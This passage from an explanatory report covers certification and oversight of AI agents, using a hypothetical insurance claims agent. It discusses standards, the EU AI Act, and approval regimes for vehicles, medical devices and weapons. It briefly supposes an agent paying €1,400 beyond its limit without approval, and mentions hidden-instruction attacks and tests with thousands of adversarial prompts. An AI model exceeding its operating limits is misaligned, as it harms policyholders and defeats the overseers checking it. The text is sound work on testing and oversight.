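| Testing | A laboratory or the certification body's own testers | They run claims that experts have judged, try to break each limit, plant errors among the handlers' files and stop the agent |
| Decision | Someone at the certification body who took no part in the testing | This person grants the certificate, refuses it or narrows its scope |
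| Surveillance | The certification body | It repeats some tests at set intervals and looks for changes that nobody reported |
| Suspension or withdrawal | The certification body | It suspends the certificate while the applicants correct a fault, and withdraws it if they don't |

The applicants have most influence over the scope. They might ask for a certificate that covers only payments of up to €1,000, arguing that people decide the refusals. The certificate would be accurate and cover 800 of the agent's 1,000 daily decisions, but it would leave out the decisions most likely to harm patients. If the certification body accepts a scope like this, it should print the exclusions on the certificate as prominently as the agent's name.

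Suppose the applicants include the refusals in their application, and the certification body will accept errors in at most 0.2% of them. The small payments pass, but the refusals fail because about 6% are still wrong after the claims handler's 45-second reviews, and even five-minute reviews would leave 2% wrong. To reach 0.2% with five-minute reviews, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 10% to 1%. Until then, the certification body could certify the agent for small payments and queries, on condition that staff decide all other claims from the original documents and deal with every unanswered query.

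The certificate also needs rules about change, agreed before anyone has a reason to dispute them:

| Change | Who makes it | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A different language model, or a new version of the same one | The software company or its supplier | Void until the agent passes the tests again, because any decision could change |
| A new tool, such as a web browser | The software company | Void until testers have tried the new actions and the new ways to attack the agent |
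| A payment ceiling of €5,000 instead of €1,000 | The insurer | Does not cover the larger payments |
| Use for travel insurance | The insurer | Does not cover travel claims, but still covers health claims |
| Half as much staff time for unanswered queries | The insurer | Suspended until the insurer restores the time or shows that the queries still get proper attention |
| A corrected spelling in a letter | Either | None, but the applicants record it |

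Regular surveillance cannot replace a duty to report these changes. If the supplier replaced the language model the day after a test, the agent would make about 73,000 small payments before the next quarterly test, or 292,000 before the next yearly one. The software company's contract with the supplier should therefore keep the model version fixed, or at least require notice of any change.

Losing the certificate would not stop the insurer from using the agent, because the insurer doesn't need one to do so. Withdrawal has an effect only if someone requires the certificate, such as a regulator, a business customer or the company that insures the insurer against mistakes.

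### Certificates for the organisation

The software company might offer the insurer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 instead. This international standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and handling of risk. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes the two audits an organisation has to pass. In the first, auditors spend one or two days reading documents and meeting the staff responsible. In the second, usually 4 to 12 weeks later, they check whether the management system works in practice.

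A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the bodies that issue these certificates. According to iTeh Standards, which sells the text, it covers auditors' technical competence, scope definition, surveillance, recertification, and suspension and withdrawal. A certificate from an accredited body therefore gives a buyer reasonable evidence that qualified people examined how the company manages AI.

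The buyer has much less evidence about any particular product. Suppose the software company's procedures require a manager to set a maximum error rate before each release. The manager chooses 10% for proposed refusals, the testers measure 9.8%, and the manager approves the release. An auditor might question the 10%, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum, and the company followed its procedure. The company could pass the audit even though nearly one in ten of its agent's proposed refusals was wrong.

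| What a buyer may wrongly infer | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|
| An independent body tested the claims agent | The auditors examined the management system, and may have looked at the records of a different product |
| Reviewers catch the agent's mistakes | The reviewers work for the insurer, which the auditors never visited |
| The certificate applies to this version | It covers the organisation, so it stays valid when the company changes the model |
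| The product meets the AI Act | The Act has requirements that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover |

Even the Act's rules on management go further than the standard. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a strategy for complying with the law, including the conformity assessment. Slides from BSI (2026), the British standards body, show nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that meets this requirement. BSI sells certification and training, so it benefits if companies think they need a further standard, but the wording of Article 17 supports its point.

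An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still worth asking for, because a company that keeps good records and investigates its failures is more likely to notice when its agent goes wrong. The certificate is a reason to expect good test results for the agent, but the buyer should also ask to see those results.

### The AI Act's two routes

The AI Act requires an assessment of high-risk systems, but often lets the provider do it. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and design process against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. Under the other route, a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments, examines the provider's quality management system and documentation. It may also run its own tests, and it issues a certificate that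 it can suspend or withdraw.

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as benefits, hiring, credit and the pricing of health insurance | Internal control |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards and chooses internal control |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added |
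| The claims agent | None, because it is probably not high-risk |

When a notified body takes part, its identification number follows the CE marking. The marking on the benefits office's system would have no number, but few people who see it will know to look for one.

The European Union's 2026 regulation made the Commission's AI Office responsible for any outside assessment required for a high-risk system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Notified bodies carry out the assessment, and the provider pays for it. The change does not affect AI in regulated products, so it mainly concerns biometric systems from companies that also develop models.

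The regulation also lists the types of system that an organisation can apply to assess as a notified body. The list includes regulated products and biometric systems, but not systems for benefits, hiring or credit. Separate codes describe the technology, and the one for emerging technologies mentions agentic AI. Lawmakers evidently expect notified bodies to assess some agents, but only those that are part of a regulated product or process biometric data.

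Bodies that already assess medical devices or other listed products may also check the AI Act's requirements, if their existing approval shows that they meet certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

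### Standards that are still missing

Both exceptions depend on harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

EN 18286 is the first such standard for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert reports that it became applicable on 14 October 2026. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by CEN-CENELEC, the two European standards organisations that wrote the standard, calls it a fundamental step towards compliance. EN 18286 is another management standard. It helps a provider meet Article 17 but creates no presumption that a system is accurate or that people can oversee it.

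The standards that deal more directly with the system were unfinished in July 2026, when the Luxembourg government published Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The document lists standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets as still in development, as well as a framework for conformity assessment. Until the relevant standards are ready, providers of biometric systems cannot choose internal control.

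The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, covers several problems that the benefits office and the claims agent illustrate. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body, the draft has clauses on:

- how quickly a person has to react;
- what to do when nobody could intervene in real time;
- overloaded reviewers;
- testing for automation bias;
- functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

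It also distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. A certification body could use these categories to describe the oversight of the claims agent's payments, queries and refusals separately.

According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft has a section on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, but a system could pass the provider's tests with reviewers who have five minutes per file and then be used by an insurer that gives its reviewers 45 seconds.

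The public enquiry on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The standards organisations may be able to publish the standard sooner than usual under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which lets them skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and leave comments for the next version. If they use it for the oversight standard, providers will get their presumption of conformity earlier, but from a text with known objections unresolved. ISO/IEC 42105, the international guidance on human oversight, was also still in development in July. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives February 2026 as the end of the public enquiry on that guidance.

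### A certificate for autonomy

None of these standards would certify how independently an agent acts. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate that does, based on their five levels of autonomy, which are defined by the user's role. It would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata before working with the agent.

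To get a certificate, a developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The third party could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company. It would run its own private evaluations, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to change the agent or the argument.

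The evaluations would use the experiment from the second section, which finds the least help an agent needs to succeed. A person or another AI system stands by and records every contribution. Suppose the claims agent has to decide 95% of a set of test claims correctly. The evaluator expects it to be at L4, where the user only gives approvals, and starts there to save money. With approvals, the agent gets 96% right. The evaluator then withdraws the approvals, and the score falls to 88%. The agent needs approvals to pass, so the result is L4. Starting without any help could take up to five rounds, compared with two here.

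This result shows that the agent needs approvals to do well, but not that it will wait for them. To check that, a tester has to give the agent a reason to pay €1,400 without approval and see whether anything stops it. The result also depends on the helper in the evaluation, who is presumably paying attention. If the insurer's handler approves everything, the agent will perform at 88%, as it did alone, but it will still be certified at L4.

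The level alone is also a poor measure of danger. Feng and colleagues give the example of an L5 agent that can earn money on its own and an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same. The two agents pose similar risks, but a test of what each can do alone would rate the L4 agent as safer.

A change to the agent's specifications or environment would void the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. For example, a new tool that can edit a database would count as a change because it creates new situations in which the agent might need approval. The issuer should treat staffing as part of the environment, because otherwise cutting the reviewers' time would not count.

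### Schemes that companies can already use

Companies can already buy a certificate for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes a standard called AIUC-1, which covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including a founder of Anthropic.

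The audit firm Schellman says an assessment usually takes four to eight weeks. The customer first chooses which agents to include, typically starting with the riskiest. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the customer's documents, safeguards and tests, and help close them. According to Sensiba, another audit firm, an accredited auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, which are written to make it misbehave. Fin, which sells customer service agents, states in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate is valid for 12 months, with technical testing at least every three months.

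Because of these tests, AIUC-1 assesses an agent's behaviour much more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. But a claims agent could resist every hostile prompt and still refuse valid claims, and recognising a wrong refusal takes someone who knows the policy and the medicine. An insurer that buys a certified agent should ask whether the tests included claims like those it handles.

All of these descriptions come from companies with a commercial interest. AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents and helps customers pass. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certification body may not consult on the products it certifies, because it would be judging its own advice.

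Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast interview with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, argues that linking certification to insurance through Lloyd's of London gives the tester a financial stake in the result. This incentive works well for failures that lead to insurance claims, such as a data leak, but is weak for wrong refusals. If an agent wrongly refuses a patient who never appeals, the agent's insurer pays nothing and has little reason to look for the mistake.

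The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that promotes secure cloud computing, lets companies in its STAR registry of security assessments add the AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries. Sensiba says the Alliance helped develop AIUC-1. The trustmark in the registry repeats the result of the AIUC-1 assessment, so it does not give buyers a second opinion on the agent.

CREST, a non-profit body for the cybersecurity industry, accredits the testers instead of the agents. It launched two accreditations in the summer of 2026 that buyers could easily confuse. Simpson (2026) announced one in July for security firms that use AI in their own work, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to receive it. The other is for firms that test other organisations' AI systems, and *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber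 firms* (Tarre, 2026) reported it in August. An insurer that wants a firm to attack its claims agent needs one with the August accreditation, because the July one shows only that a firm uses AI responsibly.

According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, buyers had no independent way before August to verify that a testing firm understood generative AI. Professional Security quotes CREST's chief executive as saying members asked for the accreditation because clients wanted evidence of their skills. Members also benefit from the accreditation because they sell these tests. It covers security, so a firm that is excellent at finding hidden instructions in invoices may be unable to judge whether a treatment was medically necessary.

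### Whether to require certificates now

The shortage of proven testers is one reason the UK government chose to start by certifying individual professionals, rather than certifying their methods or accrediting whole firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, but independent assessors were a relatively small part of it. Another reason was that methods and technical standards were still changing. A scheme that approved a particular method might soon be out of date, while a code of ethics and an agreed set of skills would remain useful. The roadmap dates from the Starmer government, which left office in 2026.

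Waiting has drawbacks, however. Voluntary certificates mostly attract companies that expect to pass, much as the few employers that published bias audits in New York nearly all had good results. The delay harms patients whose claims an agent wrongly refuses, and they have no say in whether the insurer applies for a certificate. A legal requirement would also help create the profession, since firms have more reason to train testers when they know they will have customers. Some checks don't need mature standards. A competent engineer can establish today whether a payment tool blocks a €1,400 payment and whether the stop switch works, and anyone can calculate how much time a reviewer has for each file.

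The best argument against requiring a certificate for every agent is limited assessment capacity. Suppose that 5,000 deployments can move money or refuse a service, and that one team takes six weeks to assess each of them. A team could complete about eight assessments a year, so 100 teams would need more than six years. By the time the last agent was certified, many of the earlier certificates would be out of date. Certification bodies would be tempted to approve agents after a quick look at their documents, which would give the public little protection from agents that people already oversee only in name.

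A narrower requirement would be practical. If 500 of those deployments could refuse people essential services, the same 100 teams could assess them all in about seven and a half months. Regulators could start by requiring tests of these deployments' operating limits, stop switches and reviewers' catch rates, then extend the requirement to other agents as more testers qualified.

The AI Act already allows for something similar. Under Article 43, the Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to other Annex III uses, such as decisions on benefits, but it has to consider whether those bodies have enough capacity. To cover the claims agent, the Commission would first have to add claims handling to Annex III, which Article 7 allows if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

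## How vehicles, medical devices and weapons are approved to act without a supervisor

The insurer can run its claims agent without anyone's approval, but governments already control when some other machines may act alone. Britain has passed a law on self-driving vehicles. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised software that detects an eye disease without a doctor. The US Department of Defense reviews autonomous weapons before using them. Anyone designing rules for software agents can compare these regimes by asking what officials approve, what they compare it with, what evidence they need, who is responsible for failures, and what happens after approval.

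### Self-driving vehicles

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, officials authorise a vehicle for particular features, such as one that drives on motorways. According to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, each authorisation must specify whether the feature needs a "user in charge". A feature that drives for only part of a journey needs one because somebody has to drive the rest, but a driverless taxi does not.

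A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. Officials judge this for the places and conditions in which the vehicle will drive itself, so it could pass for motorways but fail for city streets.

The meaning of "autonomously" is the most useful part for other fields. According to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, a vehicle is self-driving only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that steers itself while the driver watches the road should therefore not qualify. Its maker can sell it as driver assistance, but the driver stays responsible. A maker cannot get a weaker vehicle authorised by promising that an attentive person will catch its mistakes. Under the same rule, the benefits office could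 not count its reviewing officer as a safeguard.

According to the UK government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024), officials must have regard to a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to become safer overall. PACTS (2024), a road safety body, reports that the government also planned a fairness principle, so that the vehicles would not put vulnerable road users at a disadvantage.

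Most crash statistics cover all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Suppose that human drivers on average would have 58 serious crashes over some distance, and careful and competent drivers would have 29. A vehicle that had 40 would beat the average but fall short of the British benchmark of a careful and competent driver. Waymo's driverless taxis, with about three serious crashes against an expected 58, would meet both standards. In closer cases, officials would have to estimate how often careful and competent drivers crash, because ordinary crash records don't separate them from other drivers.

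Insurance claims provide a check on Waymo's own figures because the company has less control over claims. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Waymo staff helped write the study, so it was only partly independent. With only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%, but even 70% would be a large improvement on average drivers.

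*Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the Act also creates new legal entities responsible for how a vehicle drives, and protects the person inside from prosecution for what the vehicle does while driving itself. The main one is the authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or the software developer. If no user is in charge, a licensed operator must also deal with problems during the journey. This resembles the division between provider and deployer, except that officials check both companies before the vehicle carries anyone.

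After authorisation, the responsible company must collect and share safety data. The government can demand information, order the company to fix a fault, fine it, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, which gives companies less reason to hide what went wrong.

Nobody yet knows how well this works, because the authorisation scheme was not in force when the Act passed. In 2025 the government was aiming to start it in the second half of 2027.

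On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer will need a safety case and a company-wide system for managing safety. A manufacturer could meet ISO/IEC 42001 through good management alone, but under the new rules its safety case must cover the vehicle itself.

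Draft Regulation 185, one of the new texts, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) received it on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless enough of those countries object within six months of being notified, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating the same tests, but one lenient authority could approve a weak safety case for several countries. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but does not regard them as definitive validation of the technology.

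### An eye test without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for this damage. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review article, describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty.

The FDA approved the software for a narrow task. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes of an adult who has diabetes but no diagnosis of eye disease, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. It doesn't look for other eye diseases or choose a treatment.

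The evidence came from a trial with 900 patients at 10 US primary care sites, which *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports. Each patient also had more detailed photographs and scans taken by certified photographers, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The researchers counted the software as right when it agreed with the specialists about whether the patient had more than mild disease. They had set minimum scores in advance:

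| Measure | Minimum | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients the software detected) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (share of other patients it correctly cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The software also produced a usable result for 96.1% of patients. Its specificity is clearly above the minimum. Its sensitivity met the target but is less certain, because only 198 patients had the disease. The interval includes values below 85%, so the true sensitivity may be slightly below the target.

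At these rates, if a clinic tested 1,000 similar patients, of whom 238 had the disease, the software would detect about 208 cases and miss 30. It would also refer about 71 people unnecessarily. Whether missing 30 is acceptable depends on what would have happened without the software. If only half of the patients with the disease would have seen a specialist, and the specialist would have detected 95% of their cases, only 113 cases would have been detected. But among the 119 patients who would have seen the specialist, the software would detect about 104 cases, nine fewer than the specialist. The software helps most where patients would otherwise not be examined, and could do harm if clinics used it to replace good examinations.

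The trial compared the software with expert grading of higher-quality images, a better standard than the judgment of the doctors it might replace. The software therefore could not pass merely by repeating the mistakes of busy clinicians.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, instead of leaving it with the clinician, but calls this arrangement exceptional. Elsewhere in medicine, a doctor who relies on software usually has no such protection.

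Since 2018 the FDA has cleared other autonomous systems for the same disease, including EyeArt in 2020, and companies are still testing new ones in the same way. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one of these, AEYE-DS, in three trials with more than 1,200 patients. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. These later systems show that regulators can repeat the procedure for one well-defined question, but they offer little help in deciding how to approve software with a wider task.

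A change to the product can require another trial. The company that makes IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study, which took almost nine months to enrol patients at eight clinics. The company paid for the study, and the FDA advised on its design and statistical tests. The researchers publicly registered their plan 26 days after enrolment began, so the registration protects slightly less well against later changes to the targets.

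US law now offers a quicker route for changes that a maker can foresee. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the maker uses the plan to list the intended changes, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The maker then doesn't need to apply again to release a change that follows the plan.

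Suppose the maker of an eye-screening system expects to add a second camera. Its plan could require staff to photograph 800 patients with both cameras, and allow the release only if sensitivity stays above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. If sensitivity with the new camera were only 83%, the company would have to improve the camera or leave it out. The company could not use the plan to start detecting glaucoma, because that would change the device's purpose.

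The FDA has to trust the maker more under such a plan because it doesn't review each result before release. But the agency decides on the tests and passing scores before the maker has a finished update it is eager to sell.

### Autonomous weapons

The US military's rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it, so the definition, like the British test for vehicles, does not depend on an alert supervisor.

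Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before the military uses it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Before development, the officials check that the design confines each attack to a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or request operator input. Before use, they check operator training and the results of realistic tests that include possible enemy interference. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that a system exists to monitor changes in its use and surroundings.

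The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence", and how much is sufficient depends on the consequences of an unintended attack. It sets no maximum error rate and does not compare the weapon's performance with a soldier's. The risk must be acceptable for the mission but need not be as low as possible. Operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that still has no clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same rules can therefore cover weapons as different as a ship's missile defences and an attack drone, but an outsider cannot tell from them how well a weapon must perform.

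Many weapons do not need the senior review. It does not apply to supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles and other equipment, or to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The second exemption depends partly on the weapon's intended use, so a drone that could choose its own targets might avoid the review if the military intended it only for targets an operator chose. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse such categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights when the military deploys a weapon.

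The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no weapon had met the conditions for review or the department had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department declined to discuss particular weapons when asked again four years later. As with New York's hiring law, the public cannot tell whether the rule rarely applies or officials avoid it. Congress has since made this somewhat easier for itself to check by enacting a provision on notification of waivers, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

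The directive is due to change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a new policy for AI in national security. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* reports that the memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risk that a rapid update would shorten testing or reduce human judgment.

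The 90 days ended on 3 September. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 version as the department's policy, which suggests that the update was late or unpublished.

Meanwhile, military plans are moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes April 2026 guidance in which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. At the congressional hearing that Military Times covered, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn warned, in effect, of nominal oversight, arguing that an approval button does not prove control.

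Monitoring after approval may also be weaker than the rules suggest. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, but any that are fielded without a monitoring plan will be hard to correct.

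The directive holds people responsible for an attack regardless of what the weapon selected, but investigators may not be able to tell what part the AI played. A draft defence bill from a Senate committee would put the review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses. It would also make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for checking these weapons, although the government had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, the bill had been stuck in the Senate since July 2026.

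### What carries over to software agents

| | British vehicles | US eye screening | US weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials approve | A vehicle's self-driving features, for stated places and conditions | Software for one disease, with a specified camera and type of patient | A weapon, for stated missions, targets and surroundings |
| Comparator | Careful and competent human drivers | Experts with better images, plus minimum scores | No human benchmark or error rate |
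| Evidence | Assessment against published safety principles | A clinical trial with targets set in advance | Realistic tests, including enemy interference |
| Who answers for failures | The authorised company and any licensed operator | The manufacturer, by contract | Commanders and operators |
| After approval | Data sharing, investigations, fines and suspension | A new application, or a pre-agreed plan for changes | Monitoring, retesting and a new review after major changes |

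The rules for vehicles, medical devices and weapons all tie approval to stated conditions. A regulator could likewise approve the claims agent only within the operating limits its insurer has written. The rules for vehicles and medical devices also make a named company responsible for each failure. For the claims agent, the software company could be responsible for wrong decisions and breaches of the operating limits, and the insurer for staffing and unanswered queries. Policyholders should be able to complain to either company, because they can't know which one caused the problem.

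Under the British benchmark, the insurer could not use its hurried reviews as the baseline. If 3% of refusals were wrong when experienced handlers had the full documents and enough time, the agent would have to match that figure instead of the present 6%. If even careful handlers did badly, the regulator could set a fixed minimum score judged by a panel of experts, as in the eye trial.

Compulsory reporting should also carry over, as it already has in algorithmic trading. A regulator could require the insurer to report every refusal it reverses on appeal, every payment that breaks a limit and every emergency stop. If one in five wrongly refused patients appealed, the insurer's five wrong refusals a day would produce about one report a day. That would reveal a problem within weeks, though the regulator would have to allow for the four in five patients missing from the figures.

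These approval methods work much less well for agents with open-ended tasks. The eye software does one task, and a self-driving car does one job, though in endlessly varied situations. An office assistant might do 200 kinds of work. Showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 error-free trials for each kind, or 60,000 in total. At ten minutes per trial, experts would spend 10,000 hours judging the results, which would not cover any other kind of work the assistant was given. Many of these tasks also lack an agreed human standard to compare the assistant with.

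Frequent model changes are a problem even for agents with narrow tasks. If a supplier replaced the claims agent's language model every three months, a nine-month trial like the one for the handheld eye camera would produce results for a version no longer in use. But testing an agent on claims is quicker than testing a device on patients. A test on 1,500 claims takes 250 expert hours, so testing four new models a year would take 1,000 hours.

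A change control plan could make that routine. It might allow the software company to install a new version of the same supplier's model if that version passed a test on 1,500 fresh claims, stayed within every operating limit and did not follow hidden instructions that the company had not seen. The old version would stay in use until the new one passed. The insurer would be in a weaker position than the maker of the eye software, which controls its own algorithm. If the supplier withdrew the old model before the new one was ready, staff would have to take over all 1,000 decisions a day, which is another reason for the supplier's contract to require notice.

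Such a plan would not work for the office assistant as a whole, because nobody could list all its tasks or set passing scores for them. A regulator could still approve it for particular jobs, such as sorting invoices or scheduling appointments, each with its own limits and tests. For anything else, the assistant could prepare work but not carry it out, and a person with enough time to consider it would have to decide.

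## Checking that the system in use is still the one approved

A change control plan protects policyholders only if someone can tell which version of the agent is running. After approval, an inspector has to check both whether this is the approved version and whether it is doing only the approved work, because either can change without the other. If the software company replaces the claims agent's language model overnight, the agent is no longer the approved version, though it may still stay within every limit. If the insurer's underwriters start using the agent's notes to set premiums, the agent is doing unapproved work even though nobody has changed it.

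### Fingerprinting the approved version

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different code.

When a certification body approves the claims agent, it can fingerprint each part separately and keep the list. Suppose an inspector recalculates the codes three months later and gets these results, shortened to four characters:

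| Part of the agent | Approved | Found | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 7f3a | 7f3a | Unchanged |
| Tools | c218 | c218 | Unchanged |
| Permissions | 05be | e94d | Someone has changed them |
| Language model | Name only | Same name | Very little, because the supplier holds the model |

The inspector can then open the permissions file and find that the payment ceiling is now €5,000. A single fingerprint for the whole agent would have shown only that something had changed, and that change might have been a corrected spelling in a letter.

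If the codes are compared only every three months, an unapproved change could go unnoticed for up to that long. The insurer could instead have the payment tool compare them before every order and reject the order if they differ, so that such a change would stop payments at once.

Fingerprints don't work for everything the approval covers. The handlers' working time isn't in any file, and if the agent keeps notes on clinics, its memory changes every day. For parts like these, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) recommends saving dated snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policy settings. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, warns that a substantial modification may be practically impossible to measure without a replayable history. With a snapshot, an inspector could restore the agent as it was on 3 March, give it a disputed claim again, and see whether its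 notes from that time explain the decision.

### What hardware attestation adds

The inspector also has to trust whoever calculates the fingerprints. A company that wanted to hide a change could simply send the old codes. Hardware attestation makes this harder by having a chip in the computer report what the computer has loaded. It works roughly like this:

1. The inspector sends the computer a new random number.
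2. The chip takes the fingerprint of the software that the computer loaded into a protected area.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the fingerprint against the approved one.

The random number prevents the company from reusing an answer it recorded before the change. The company also doesn't have to disclose its software, since the inspector needs only the fingerprint.

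Attestation shows what software the computer loaded, but not whether that software works well. It also doesn't prove that the insurer's claims went to that computer rather than another one, unless the connection depends on a key held in the protected area. The inspector also has to trust the chip maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into these protected areas, especially when they have physical access to the machine.

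### When the supplier changes the model

When the software company sends the claims agent's requests to the supplier, it specifies a model by name, and the supplier decides which model runs under that name. If the supplier replaces the model but keeps the name, every fingerprint on the software company's side still matches. The supplier can also change the agent's behaviour without replacing the model, for example by adding a filter or compressing the model to save money.

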